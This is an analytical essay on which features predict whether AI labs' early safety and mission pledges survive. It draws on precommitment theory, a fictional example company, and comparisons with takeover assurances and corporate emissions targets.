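# Features that predict whether an AI lab's early safety or mission pledge survives

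## What counts as a pledge, and when has it survived?

Companies have made public promises about how they will build advanced AI, often while they were young, small or about to be bought. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter on OpenAI's website still included that promise in June 2026, but the new principles OpenAI published that April leave the promise out (Euronews, 2026).

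OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company has kept the promise's wording and has never stood aside for a rival. One person could therefore say the promise has survived, another could say it has not, and a third might object that the situation it covers has not yet arisen. Comparing promises like this one across companies requires fixed definitions of "pledge" and "survived".

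Four companies made most of the promises in question. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015 and has since restructured into a for-profit business (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published rules for handling dangerous models in September 2023. They were the first rules of their kind, and other companies then adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind is Google's AI division. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI teams, in 2023, according to TIME. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started as a social network, so it made its AI pledges long after its founding.

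### What counts as a pledge

A pledge is a public or contractual statement by a company that it will or will not do something later. Pledges can be hard to tell from vague statements of good intent, a problem that political scientists have also faced in studying election promises. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, count a statement as a pledge only if researchers could gather evidence and argue that the party did or did not do what it said. Soft wording such as "we support" can qualify, but a promise that the government will show respect for families does not, however firmly it is worded, because it is untestable.

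Even trained coders disagree about what counts as a pledge. Nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of one Canadian party's manifesto, and on average two coders agreed on 74 percent of them. Seven researchers then judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges, and agreement averaged 93 percent. The second task was easier because everyone used the same evidence, collected by one country specialist. Still, the gap suggests that people will argue more about whether a company made a promise than about whether it kept the promise.

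The political scientists' definition is a little too strict for AI companies. It would exclude most vague pledges, making it impossible to find out whether they fail sooner than specific ones. A looser definition works better, under which a statement is a pledge if at least one imaginable act by the company would plainly contradict it. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would share any patents with the world, which is easy to check. It also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. That is vague, but it counts because a ban on publishing would plainly contradict it. The statement's hope that AI will be an extension of individual human wills does not count, because no act by the company would plainly contradict it.

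Some companies now specify which of their statements are pledges. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress on them publicly. It would therefore break a pledge if it failed to publish the grades, but not if it missed a goal.

### Where pledges appear

The founding statement is the oldest kind of document and usually the loosest. OpenAI's was a short announcement with no conditions and no other party to it. A charter comes later, is more deliberate, and sets out the principles a company means to follow as it grows. OpenAI wrote its charter after two years of work on its strategy, and took comments from people outside the company.

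Most of the detailed pledges are in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules for testing their most capable models and for responding when a model reaches a set danger threshold. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023. The company first names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that capability, typically before release and often during training. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must have security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model and measures that stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability. If these safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or stops training, and a promise to do so is called a pause pledge.

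METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a framework, including all four introduced above. All twelve included a procedure for changing the framework later, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

Companies have also made commitments to governments. In May 2024, sixteen companies, again including these four (Google signed for DeepMind), agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

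A pledge written into a contract has a counterparty, the other party to the agreement. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, it wrote part of its mission into its fundraising terms by capping the returns that investors and employees could earn. In a later essay, OpenAI cited both this cap and its charter's promise to assist a rival as ways to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. The two differ a good deal legally because only the cap had counterparties, though these were the same people whose earnings it limited.

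The last kind of pledge is the acquisition term, a condition the seller obtains from the buyer. In 2014, Google promised DeepMind's leaders that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. TIME reported that the technology has since reached military customers through Google's cloud business, and Fortune (2026) reported that Google had signed an AI deal with the Pentagon by May 2026.

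### Survival on paper and survival in conduct

A pledge survives on paper if its text still stands and hasn't been weakened. It survives in conduct if the company did what the pledge required when that meant making a sacrifice. A pledge can survive in either sense without surviving in the other.

Suppose Halden, a small company that makes face-recognition software, announces in 2020 that it will never sell to police forces. Four years later the pledge is still on its website, but a reseller has supplied the software to three police forces with Halden's knowledge, and Halden has taken its share of the price. The pledge has survived on paper but not in conduct. Now suppose instead that new managers delete the pledge in 2023 without telling anyone, and a year later turn down a large police order because the engineers would hate it. The pledge has failed on paper, although the company acted as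 it required. The deletion still matters, because the next managers to receive such an order could accept it without breaking a public promise.

### The coding rule

For every pledge, we record the date, the exact wording, what the lab gave up when it made the pledge, what triggers it, who enforces it, and a single status.

A pledge's wording needs a date attached, because companies edit old pages. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the day OpenAI was founded, quotes the company's hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. In June 2026 the copy on OpenAI's site, still dated 2015, reads "as possible", without "safely", so anyone relying on that page alone would miss the original pledge's safety qualification. Companies revise their frameworks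 more openly and more often. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. For one version, Anthropic records that it amended a single footnote, which widened the class of insiders its security standard need not protect against.

The cost when made is whatever the company gave up on the day of the pledge. For Halden, that would be any police orders it already had.

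A trigger is the event on which a conditional pledge comes due. For the charter promise, OpenAI's example of a typical trigger was the rival project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it did not say who would make that estimate. Triggers in safety frameworks depend on test results and are easier to recognise, though the company usually runs the tests. OpenAI's own evaluations led it to announce, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the top cyber threshold in its framework. An unconditional pledge such as Halden's has no such trigger and comes due whenever someone gives the company a reason to break it.

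An enforcer is a person or body outside the company's management that can penalize the company for breaking a pledge. A court, regulator or counterparty can be an enforcer, but an internal committee that advises the chief executive cannot. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. It also matters which document contains the promise. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) uses a separate document to explain how it meets such legal requirements, and keeps its older framework for practices that go further than the law.

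The status is one of five.

| Status | What must have happened | Halden's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Kept when tested | The pledge came due, keeping it cost something, the company did what the wording required, and the wording still stands | Halden turns down a large police order |
| Untested | The pledge has not come due, or keeping it has cost nothing so far | No police force has ever asked |
| Revised | The company openly weakened or withdrew the wording before any breach | Halden announces that it will now sell to police for missing-person searches |
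| Lapsed | The wording disappeared, or a promised act never came, and the company announced nothing | Halden deletes the sentence and tells nobody |
| Broken | The company did what the wording ruled out, or refused what it required, while the wording stood | Halden sells through a reseller |

If a company breaks a pledge and then rewrites it to fit what it did, the pledge still counts as broken. Otherwise, any company could erase a broken pledge from its record by rewriting it. If a company keeps the wording but interprets it as requiring less, the ordinary meaning of the original wording determines the pledge's status. A change that makes a pledge stricter does not count as a revision.

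"Kept when tested" also covers pledges that varied widely in how hard they were to keep. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That pledge counts as kept when tested, but keeping it took only some staff time, so it is weaker evidence than if Anthropic had refused a contract to keep it. Each pledge's status therefore has to be listed with what the lab gave up to keep it.

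A pledge's status depends on what happened, regardless of what anyone intended. PolitiFact, the American fact-checking organisation, used the same rule for *The Obameter*, its record of Barack Obama's 533 campaign promises, after finding that it could not rate a politician's intentions or effort. If Congress blocked a promise, PolitiFact rated it broken. Likewise, a safeguard that a company drops under pressure from a competitor still counts as dropped. The rule here is stricter than its models because its five statuses give no partial credit. PolitiFact has a rating for compromises, and Thomson and colleagues count partial fulfilment as fulfilment in their main analysis. This difference alone will make success rates from election research look somewhat better.

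### Why an untested pledge does not count as kept

A company that means its pledge and one that does not will behave the same way until keeping it requires a sacrifice, so a company's conduct before then is no evidence of whether it means the pledge.

Counting untested pledges as kept would also distort the totals. Suppose that, of ten pledges, six have never come due, two passed a test that required a sacrifice, and two failed one. The survival rate is 50 percent among the tested pledges, but 80 percent if the untested ones count as successes. Pledges with remote triggers stay untested longest, so a remote trigger would seem to protect a pledge when it had only postponed the test.

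Election research has a milder version of the problem, because some election pledges only promise to keep things as they are. Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89 percent of these status-quo pledges, against 59 percent of all their pledges. The researchers left them out of their main analysis because they considered them different in kind. By their figures, this lowers the overall rate only from 59 to about 56 percent, since just 755 of the 8,547 pledges were status-quo pledges. (These counts come from the 2016 manuscript; the published study, by Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017), covers over 20,000 pledges in 12 countries.) The untested share could be much larger among AI pledges, since many of them concern machines that do not exist yet.

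Leaving untested pledges out of the success rate is unfair to some good ones, because a pledge can work so well that it is never tested. If every police force knows that Halden will refuse, none will ask, and Halden's promise will count as untested. But an outsider cannot tell a pledge that prevents temptation from one that has merely been lucky, so PolitiFact's practice of labelling promises it could not yet judge "Not Yet Rated" seems right here too.

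### Whether a pledge should have survived

A pledge's status does not show whether keeping the pledge was right. If a lab published full instructions for building a dangerous model because it had promised openness, its pledge would be classed as "kept when tested", though publishing might do great harm. OpenAI recognized this problem in its 2018 charter, where it said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

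Anthropic has given the fullest argument for dropping a pledge. In February 2026 it removed a pause pledge from its policy, reasoning that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic itself wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the pause commitment is gone and adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. The pledge's status is "revised", whether one finds the argument persuasive or suspects that it is convenient.

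## What does precommitment theory predict about which pledges fail first?

A company can make a pledge sincerely and still break it. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have studied how this happens, usually with individuals or governments. They study precommitment, which means taking a step now that makes it harder or impossible to back out later. The classic texts long predate today's AI companies, but they give reasons to expect some pledges to fail before others.

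### Why sincere plans fail

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans his spending over the years ahead will follow that plan if his money and tastes turn out as he expected. He found that in general the person will not.

The reason is discounting, which means giving a harm or benefit less weight the further off it is. A planner can be counted on to keep to a plan only if he discounts by the same proportion for each year of delay. In that case, 1958 matters just as much relative to 1957 whether he is deciding in 1956 or in 1957. Strotz thought most people start out giving extra weight to whatever is close, so their ranking of two future options can flip as the nearer one approaches.

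According to Strotz, someone who expects to abandon his plan later can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his later self. Or he can settle for the best plan that he will actually follow, which for a company would mean promising less. People often pay to precommit. Strotz himself chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

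Strotz opened his paper with the scene in the *Odyssey* where Ulysses asks his crew to tie him up. The philosopher Jon Elster built a book on it, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster held that people bind themselves only by changing something in the outside world, as Ulysses did by having himself tied up, so a firm resolution doesn't count. By that standard, a charter that managers can edit whenever they like is closer to a resolution than to a binding commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that binding oneself can also influence other people. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack.

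*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) uses a simple formula for the kind of discounting that worried Strotz. A benefit counts in full today, but its value is multiplied by βδ if it arrives after one period, βδ² after two, and so on. δ represents ordinary patience and applies equally to each period of delay. β, when it is below 1, further reduces the value of everything that is not immediate, which is present bias. When a person compares something due next period with something due the period after, the extra delay multiplies the later item's value by δ as seen from today, but by βδ once the next period arrives, so the person may change his mind.

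Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, illustrated this with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. Someone who takes the shorter massage today, but would choose the longer one if both were a week later, is patient about the future and impatient about the present.

### A worked example

Halden is an imaginary face-recognition company that promised never to sell to police forces. Its managers expect that a police force will one day offer them an order worth $10 million in profit. Filling the order would occupy engineers who could otherwise finish an entry system for hospitals. Keeping the pledge therefore means giving up $10 million when the order arrives and earning $12 million from the hospital system one year later. The managers have a present bias of 0.7, which means they value any future gain or loss at 70 percent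 of its full amount, and they don't discount in any other way.

Years before the police order arrives, both amounts lie in the future, and the managers value the hospital system at 8.4 and the order at 7, so they make the pledge sincerely. When the order comes, its 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the hospital system still counts for 8.4. They take the order, even though everything has happened as they expected.

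A sanction could stop them if it cost them more than 1.6, the gap between 10 and 8.4. But if outsiders catch only one breach in five, the sanction must exceed 8, because the managers expect to pay it only a fifth of the time. That assumes Halden pays at once. If a court took a year to impose the sanction, the managers would discount it too, and it would have to exceed about 11.4, more than the whole profit on the order.

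Now suppose that the police order turns out to be worth 15 and that Halden's managers have no present bias. They made the pledge expecting it to cost 10, which was less than 12. At 15 it is no longer worth keeping, even to people who value next year's income in full, so they break it too. A broken pledge alone therefore does not prove present bias.

| | Keeping costs 8 | Keeping costs 10 | Keeping costs 15 |
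|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias of 0.7 (12 next year counts as 8.4) | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks |
| No present bias (12 next year counts as 12) | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |

The two kinds of managers behave differently only when the cost falls between 8.4 and 12. An outsider would have to know two things to blame a breach on present bias: that the cost was roughly what the company had expected, and that keeping the pledge would still have been worthwhile in the long run. Outsiders will seldom know either.

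### Promises that have already worked

Even without present bias or a surprise, a company can have good reason to break a pledge. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams there, but once houses are standing, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the dams. Patents pose the same problem. A government promises them to encourage inventors, but once the invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it.

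Both promises are meant to influence what other people do beforehand. Once those people have acted, the government no longer has that reason to keep its word. Kydland and Prescott compared a government that does what is best at each moment, taking the past as given, with one that follows a rule chosen in advance. The first usually does worse because it ignores how people's expectations of its later choices shaped their earlier ones. This can happen even when the government is neither short-sighted nor badly motivated. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that the result holds even when all households are identical.

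Founding pledges seem especially vulnerable to this problem because a young company needs staff, money and goodwill before it has much else to offer. Halden might use its pledge to recruit engineers who would never work for a police supplier. Once they have joined, Halden already has that benefit, and the remaining deterrent to breaking the pledge is the risk that they leave or that future recruits hear about it and stay away.

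### When a pledge is cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that its speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver can expect to do better when their interests are closer.

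*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the logic with a job applicant, Sally, who wants her employer to think she is somewhat more able than she is. If the employer believed exact claims, she would always exaggerate a little. If the employer only sorts applicants into broad groups, a little exaggeration doesn't help her, and claiming to be in the next group up could get her a job she can't do. She may then tell the truth about her group. The more she wants to exaggerate, the broader the groups must be, until the employer learns nothing from her words.

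An AI company is in Sally's position if it wants the public to think it would sacrifice somewhat more for safety than it really would. The public wouldn't believe a precise claim about how much it would sacrifice, but might learn something from a general statement that it takes safety seriously. Many founding statements are vague, as one would expect when nothing backs them, and this needn't be a sign of bad faith. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, credibility, and government policy*, argued that a government agency may have to choose between being precise and being believed, and may then do best to release truthful but limited information.

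Farrell and Rabin call a stated plan self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, and both want to eat together, she has a reason to go there. But a promise to work hard is worthless between two partners who get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack, when a lone slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does. A lab's pledge to pause would be just as weak if every lab gained by carrying on regardless of what its rivals did. The pledge is more likely to help if each lab would rather pause as long as the others do too.

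### The keep-or-break condition

These ideas fit into one condition. A company breaks its pledge when

G > p × S + R

Here G is the gain from breaking the pledge, p is the probability that an enforcer detects the breach, S is the sanction, and R is the value of the reputation the company expects to lose. All four are the managers' estimates on the day the pledge comes due. For Halden, G is 1.6, so if one breach in five is caught, the sanction must be above 8 to deter a breach. If the managers also expected to lose customers worth 1 to them, a sanction above 3 would be enough.

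Reputation works by putting later income at risk. Farrell and Rabin describe two competing firms that both hold back production to keep prices high, on the understanding that if either cheats, both will go back to competing. A firm that cheats gains once and then loses the higher profits from the arrangement. This threat deters cheating only if the firm cares enough about later profits. Present bias therefore weakens R and raises G, so reputation gives the least protection to the pledges that most need it.

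People are probably more trustworthy than the condition suggests. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should, and cite experiments in which people playing for moderate stakes tended to cooperate when they expected the other player to do so. It is much less clear whether this applies to a large company with billions of dollars at stake.

### Four predictions

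Each prediction compares pledges that require about the same sacrifice to keep. Otherwise, an unprotected pledge that requires little sacrifice could outlast a well-protected one that requires a lot.

Pledges with no enforcer should fail sooner than pledges with one, because without an enforcer there is no S and the company has only its reputation to lose. But a contract doesn't guarantee an enforcer who will act. Laibson observed that a person's later self can renegotiate a commitment contract, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that don't reflect a real loss to the other side. Suppose Halden agrees to pay a civil liberties group $8 million if it ever sells to the police. The group would lose no money from a sale, so by that reasoning it might never collect. By contrast, the counterparties to OpenAI's cap on investors' returns stood to gain from removing it. The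 prediction would be wrong if companies broke pledges just as often when an enforcer had both the power to punish them and a reason to use it.

Pledges that cost nothing when made should also fail sooner, partly because an early sacrifice is evidence about a company's managers. If Halden turned away police orders worth $3 million on the day it made its pledge, its managers are more likely to be the sort who would give up $10 million later. The $3 million itself does not appear in the condition, because it is gone whether or not Halden keeps the pledge. Some early costs also lower G. If Halden had closed its police sales office, for example, it would have to rebuild one before it could sell. We could reject the prediction if free pledges survived real tests as often as pledges that were expensive from the start.

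Distance to the trigger should matter because it affects which pledges companies make. If the police had already offered the order, Halden's managers would compare 10 with 8.4 and not make the pledge. They make it only because the order is some way off. Among pledges that have come due, companies should therefore have broken a larger share of those they made far in advance. The prediction is wrong if they kept those as often as pledges made shortly before the test.

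In Laibson's formula, though, present bias discounts all future payoffs by the same proportion. With no other discounting, the managers value an order at 7 whether it is two or ten years away. If pledges made ten years ahead fail more often than pledges made two years ahead, the extra failures probably come from new managers or unexpected costs. Present bias also gives a company no reason to drop a pledge while the trigger is still remote, because keeping it still looks worthwhile.

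The effect of specificity is harder to predict, since it helps a pledge in one way and endangers it in another. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules partly because everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. A precise pledge raises p in the same way. If Halden had promised only to be "careful" about police work, it could fill the order and claim it had been careful. The theory therefore predicts that companies will act against vague pledges more often than precise ones.

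But a precise pledge also constrains a company sooner. Halden's "never" applies to the first police order and leaves no room for reinterpretation. Managers who want that order must either break the pledge openly or change its wording beforehand, and changing the wording will often do them less harm. A company may therefore formally withdraw a precise pledge first, while keeping a vague one on its website and interpreting it to require less and less. Theory predicts that companies will follow precise pledges more closely than vague ones but be less likely to keep them in writing.

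The claim about conduct would be wrong if companies honoured vague pledges at least as often as precise ones when doing so went against their interests. The claim about written pledges would be wrong if companies withdrew vague wording as early and as often as precise wording. Anyone scoring conduct needs proof of a breach, just as an enforcer does, and breaches of vague pledges are harder to prove, so vague pledges will seem to be kept more often than they are. A finding that they survive better would therefore be weak evidence against the claim about conduct, whereas a finding that they fail more often would be strong evidence for it.

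### Companies are not persons

Strotz allowed that his decision-maker could be a firm, but the theory's reach is affected by the fact that the person who made a company's pledge may have left, whereas Ulysses himself both asked for the ropes and begged for release. Strotz gave a similar example, in which the oldest of several brothers decides each year how to divide the income from an estate, and everyone knows that he will be the next to die. Each head of the family may want a different division, so the current one might set up a trust that his successors cannot undo.

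The mathematics carries over well to such cases, since Laibson took his formula from a model of how one generation values the next. But the cause of failure may be different. A new chief executive who drops a founder's pledge may have no present bias and may simply never have agreed with it. Elster similarly argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. If turnover is the cause, pledges should tend to fail soon after a change of leadership, even when they are no harder to keep than before. Distinguishing this explanation from the others will require the scored record.

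A company may also abandon a pledge for the innocent reason that it has learned something important. Strotz's theory doesn't cover this case, because his planner abandons his plan without learning anything new. Halden, for example, might discover that its software helps to locate missing children, which it couldn't have known when it made its pledge. One way to judge such a claim is to ask whether the company could have given the same reason on the day it pledged. Anthropic cited competition between developers when it removed its pause pledge in 2026. It already had rivals when it published its first policy in 2023, so their existence was not new information, though the pace of their progress may have been.

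The value of flexibility is the most serious objection, because it suggests that some pledges should never have been binding. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. People who don't know what they will want, or what choices they will have, will give something up to keep their options open. *Dynamic Commitment and Imperfect Policy Rules*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, adds that a government which does not commit today can still do so tomorrow. This makes waiting more attractive, especially when uncertainty is high. Few businesses face as much uncertainty as AI developers, so a careful AI company might reasonably decline to bind itself.

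That argument supports making fewer or more conditional pledges. It does less to justify making a firm pledge and dropping it later, because the company could have reserved the flexibility at the start. As a compromise, Kydland and Prescott suggested that governments adopt policy rules that are slow and difficult to change except in an emergency, for instance because changes take effect only after two years. A company could likewise include an escape clause that lets it relax a pledge under stated conditions, and accept a long delay before any other change. A pledge that the company can rewrite at any time and for any reason barely binds it.

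## How often do founding and acquisition pledges survive in other companies?

Precommitment theory predicts which pledges will fail first, but not how many will fail in total. Estimating that requires a base rate, which is the share of comparable pledges that companies have kept, before considering the features of a particular pledge. A broken promise by an AI lab would need a special explanation if companies generally kept nine promises in ten, but not if they kept only one in ten.

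The most obvious comparisons are the promises buyers make in technology takeovers and the social missions young companies adopt. There seems to be no systematic count of either, only individual cases. Researchers have, however, counted corporate emissions targets and election promises on a large scale.

### Takeover assurances that nobody could enforce

When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them. Facebook also told the European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the EU, that it would have no reliable way to match people's Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms under which it could link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information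 about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), such matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it.

The Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information in 2014, once in its merger filing and once in reply to a question, and not for going back on what Koum had told users. If Facebook had truthfully said that it could match the accounts but had no plans to, the Commission could not have used this rule against the 2016 change. The merger approval stood because the Commission had already considered what would happen if Facebook did match accounts and had found no harm to competition. The fine was less than 1 percent of the roughly $19 billion that Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp.

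Facebook also bought Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, in 2014. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, assured customers that they wouldn't need to log in to Facebook every time they used their headsets. In August 2020, after Luckey had left, Facebook announced that new users would need a Facebook account from that October. Luckey responded that Facebook had approved his assurances and that he had believed them. His wording ruled out only having to log in "every time", but customers had plainly understood him to mean that they could do without Facebook. The pledge was therefore broken, even though Facebook, by then renamed Meta, dropped the requirement in 2022.

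In 2007, the British chocolate maker Cadbury announced that it would close its Somerdale factory and move production to Poland. When the American company Kraft began pursuing Cadbury in September 2009, it indicated that it could keep the factory open. A week after shareholders approved the takeover in February 2010, Kraft said that the factory would close after all, with the loss of around 400 jobs, as Just Food reported.

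Kraft denied having promised anything. One of its executives called the original words a "statement of belief", according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *U.K. Criticizes Kraft On Cadbury*. The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, accepted that the belief was honest but criticized Kraft for making the statement without knowing the details of Cadbury's closure plan. Kraft learned those details only when it gained access to Cadbury's managers in late January, Baking Business reported. By the definitions used here, Kraft's statement was a pledge, because closing the factory plainly contradicted it, and Kraft broke that pledge. Unlike Facebook, Kraft does not seem to have changed its mind about what it wanted, but it made the promise before finding out whether it could keep it.

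Kraft then gave British MPs a more precise pledge that, for two years, it would make no further compulsory redundancies among Cadbury's manufacturing staff and close no more plants in the UK. Anyone could have recognised a breach of these terms, but there was still no one to enforce them. The UK Government agreed to MPs' request to monitor the pledge, but warned that it had "limited powers" to make Kraft comply or even supply information.

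### Undertakings that a regulator could enforce

British regulators responded by creating the post-offer undertaking, a promise a bidder makes about its conduct after the takeover. Bidders have been able to give one since 2015. Giving one is optional, but a company that does must keep it, as Oxford Law Blogs (2016) explained. Fortune (2016) traced the change to anger over Kraft and over the drug company Pfizer, which tried to buy AstraZeneca in 2014. Pfizer described its commitment to Britain as legally binding, and its chief executive then admitted to MPs that there would be job cuts.

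A bidder can still issue a mere statement of intention, which must be accurate and reasonable when made, according to Osborne Clarke's *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court*. If the bidder departs from it within a year, it must consult the Takeover Panel and may have to explain itself publicly. A post-offer undertaking is much stricter. The company must report to the Panel in writing, and the Panel can demand an independent supervisor and ultimately ask a court to order compliance (Conventus Law, 2016).

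SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, gave the first such undertakings when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* lists the terms. SoftBank had to double Arm's UK workforce to at least 3,498 by autumn 2021 and keep the share in technical jobs at 76.7 percent, so it could not reach the total by hiring cheaper staff. It also had to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge for at least five years and increase Arm's workforce outside the UK.

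Arm passed 3,500 UK employees in 2021, so SoftBank kept its main promise. In March 2022, about six months after the five-year promise expired, Arm announced job cuts. By October it had cut about 700 UK jobs, around 40 percent of those it had added, and 550 jobs in all other countries, according to UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022). That left about 2,800 UK employees, still roughly 1,000 more than in 2016. The headline of City A.M.'s *Chip designer Arm’s workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise* is misleading, since the workforce fell by about a fifth and the promise had already expired.

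The timing suggests that the undertakings protected UK jobs that Arm would otherwise have cut. The evidence is not conclusive, because a planned sale of Arm to the chip maker Nvidia had collapsed in February 2022, and Arm was also trimming costs before a possible stock market listing. Another doubt is that companies choose whether to give binding undertakings, and they are most likely to give them when they already plan to do what they promise. SoftBank may have wanted to expand Arm anyway. If so, the promise survived mainly because it was easy to keep, and the threat of a court order had little effect.

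When Google bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, an informal assurance became enforceable. Google said when it announced the deal in November 2019 that it would not use Fitbit's health data for advertising. The European Commission approved the purchase in December 2020 on condition that Google accept a ten-year ban on using such data from European users for advertising, with an independent trustee to monitor compliance. A company that breaches a condition of this kind risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, ten times the maximum for giving the Commission misleading information. The ban runs until about the start of 2031, so it is too early to know whether Google will keep to it for the full term.

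In these cases, buyers broke all three of the best-known informal assurances, while SoftBank kept the only enforceable undertakings that have reached the end of their term. The pattern fits the theory, but so few cases can't show how often pledges survive, especially since WhatsApp, Oculus and Somerdale became famous because the buyers broke their assurances.

### Companies with a founding mission

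In 2012 the online craft marketplace Etsy became a certified B Corporation, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy went public in 2015. To keep the label, it would have had to become a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. In 2017 activist investors pressed Etsy to cut costs, and its board replaced the chief executive. Later that year Etsy announced that it would give up the certification rather than convert.

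The label's status is "revised" because Etsy openly withdrew from it. Losing the label doesn't show whether Etsy also treated its sellers, staff or the environment worse. Etsy got new investors, then a new chief executive, and then weakened its commitment, as one would expect if turnover causes pledges to fail. But a single case can't separate the effect of turnover from that of pressure to earn more.

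There is no good figure for how often founding missions survive. Researchers could count how many companies give up the B Corporation label, but the total would be hard to interpret. Some companies leave because they fail, others because a buyer absorbs them or because the paperwork isn't worth the trouble. A company can also keep the label for years without having to make a serious sacrifice for its mission.

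### Corporate emissions targets

Researchers can count how many climate targets survive because the targets usually have a number and a date. In *Emission Impossible*, Tonello (2026) reports that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warns that many of these targets are at risk.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They took the targets from CDP, the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures. Each target had run for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of the company's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought. By 2021, 633 companies had met their targets, 88 had missed them, and 320 had stopped mentioning them and disclosed no outcome.

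Finnair, Finland's national airline, was among the companies that stopped mentioning their climate targets. Its financial statements for 2020 left out its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then, Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

The success rate depends heavily on how one counts these 320 companies. If they count as failures, 61 percent of companies kept their pledge. Leaving them out raises the rate to 88 percent, which is far too generous because a company could then improve its record by hiding its failures. Jiang and colleagues could check companies that had promised to cut emissions by a fixed total amount, and found that 63 percent of those whose targets had vanished would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320, about 72 percent of the sample reached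 their targets, whether or not they said so.

Some companies replaced their target with a more ambitious one, which may explain some of the silence. But the companies that went silent had been more likely to fall behind in earlier years. Only 15 percent of the targets that vanished did so in 2020, so the pandemic explains few of the disappearances. It may have helped some companies meet their targets by reducing travel and production, which would have slightly raised the 61 percent figure.

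Companies met their targets less often in industries where emissions are hard to cut. In the study, 71 percent of health care companies met their targets, compared with 54 percent in energy and 51 percent in materials. Of the 28 energy companies, only two openly failed, while 11 went silent about their targets. Overly demanding targets do not seem to explain the failures, since the study found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it.

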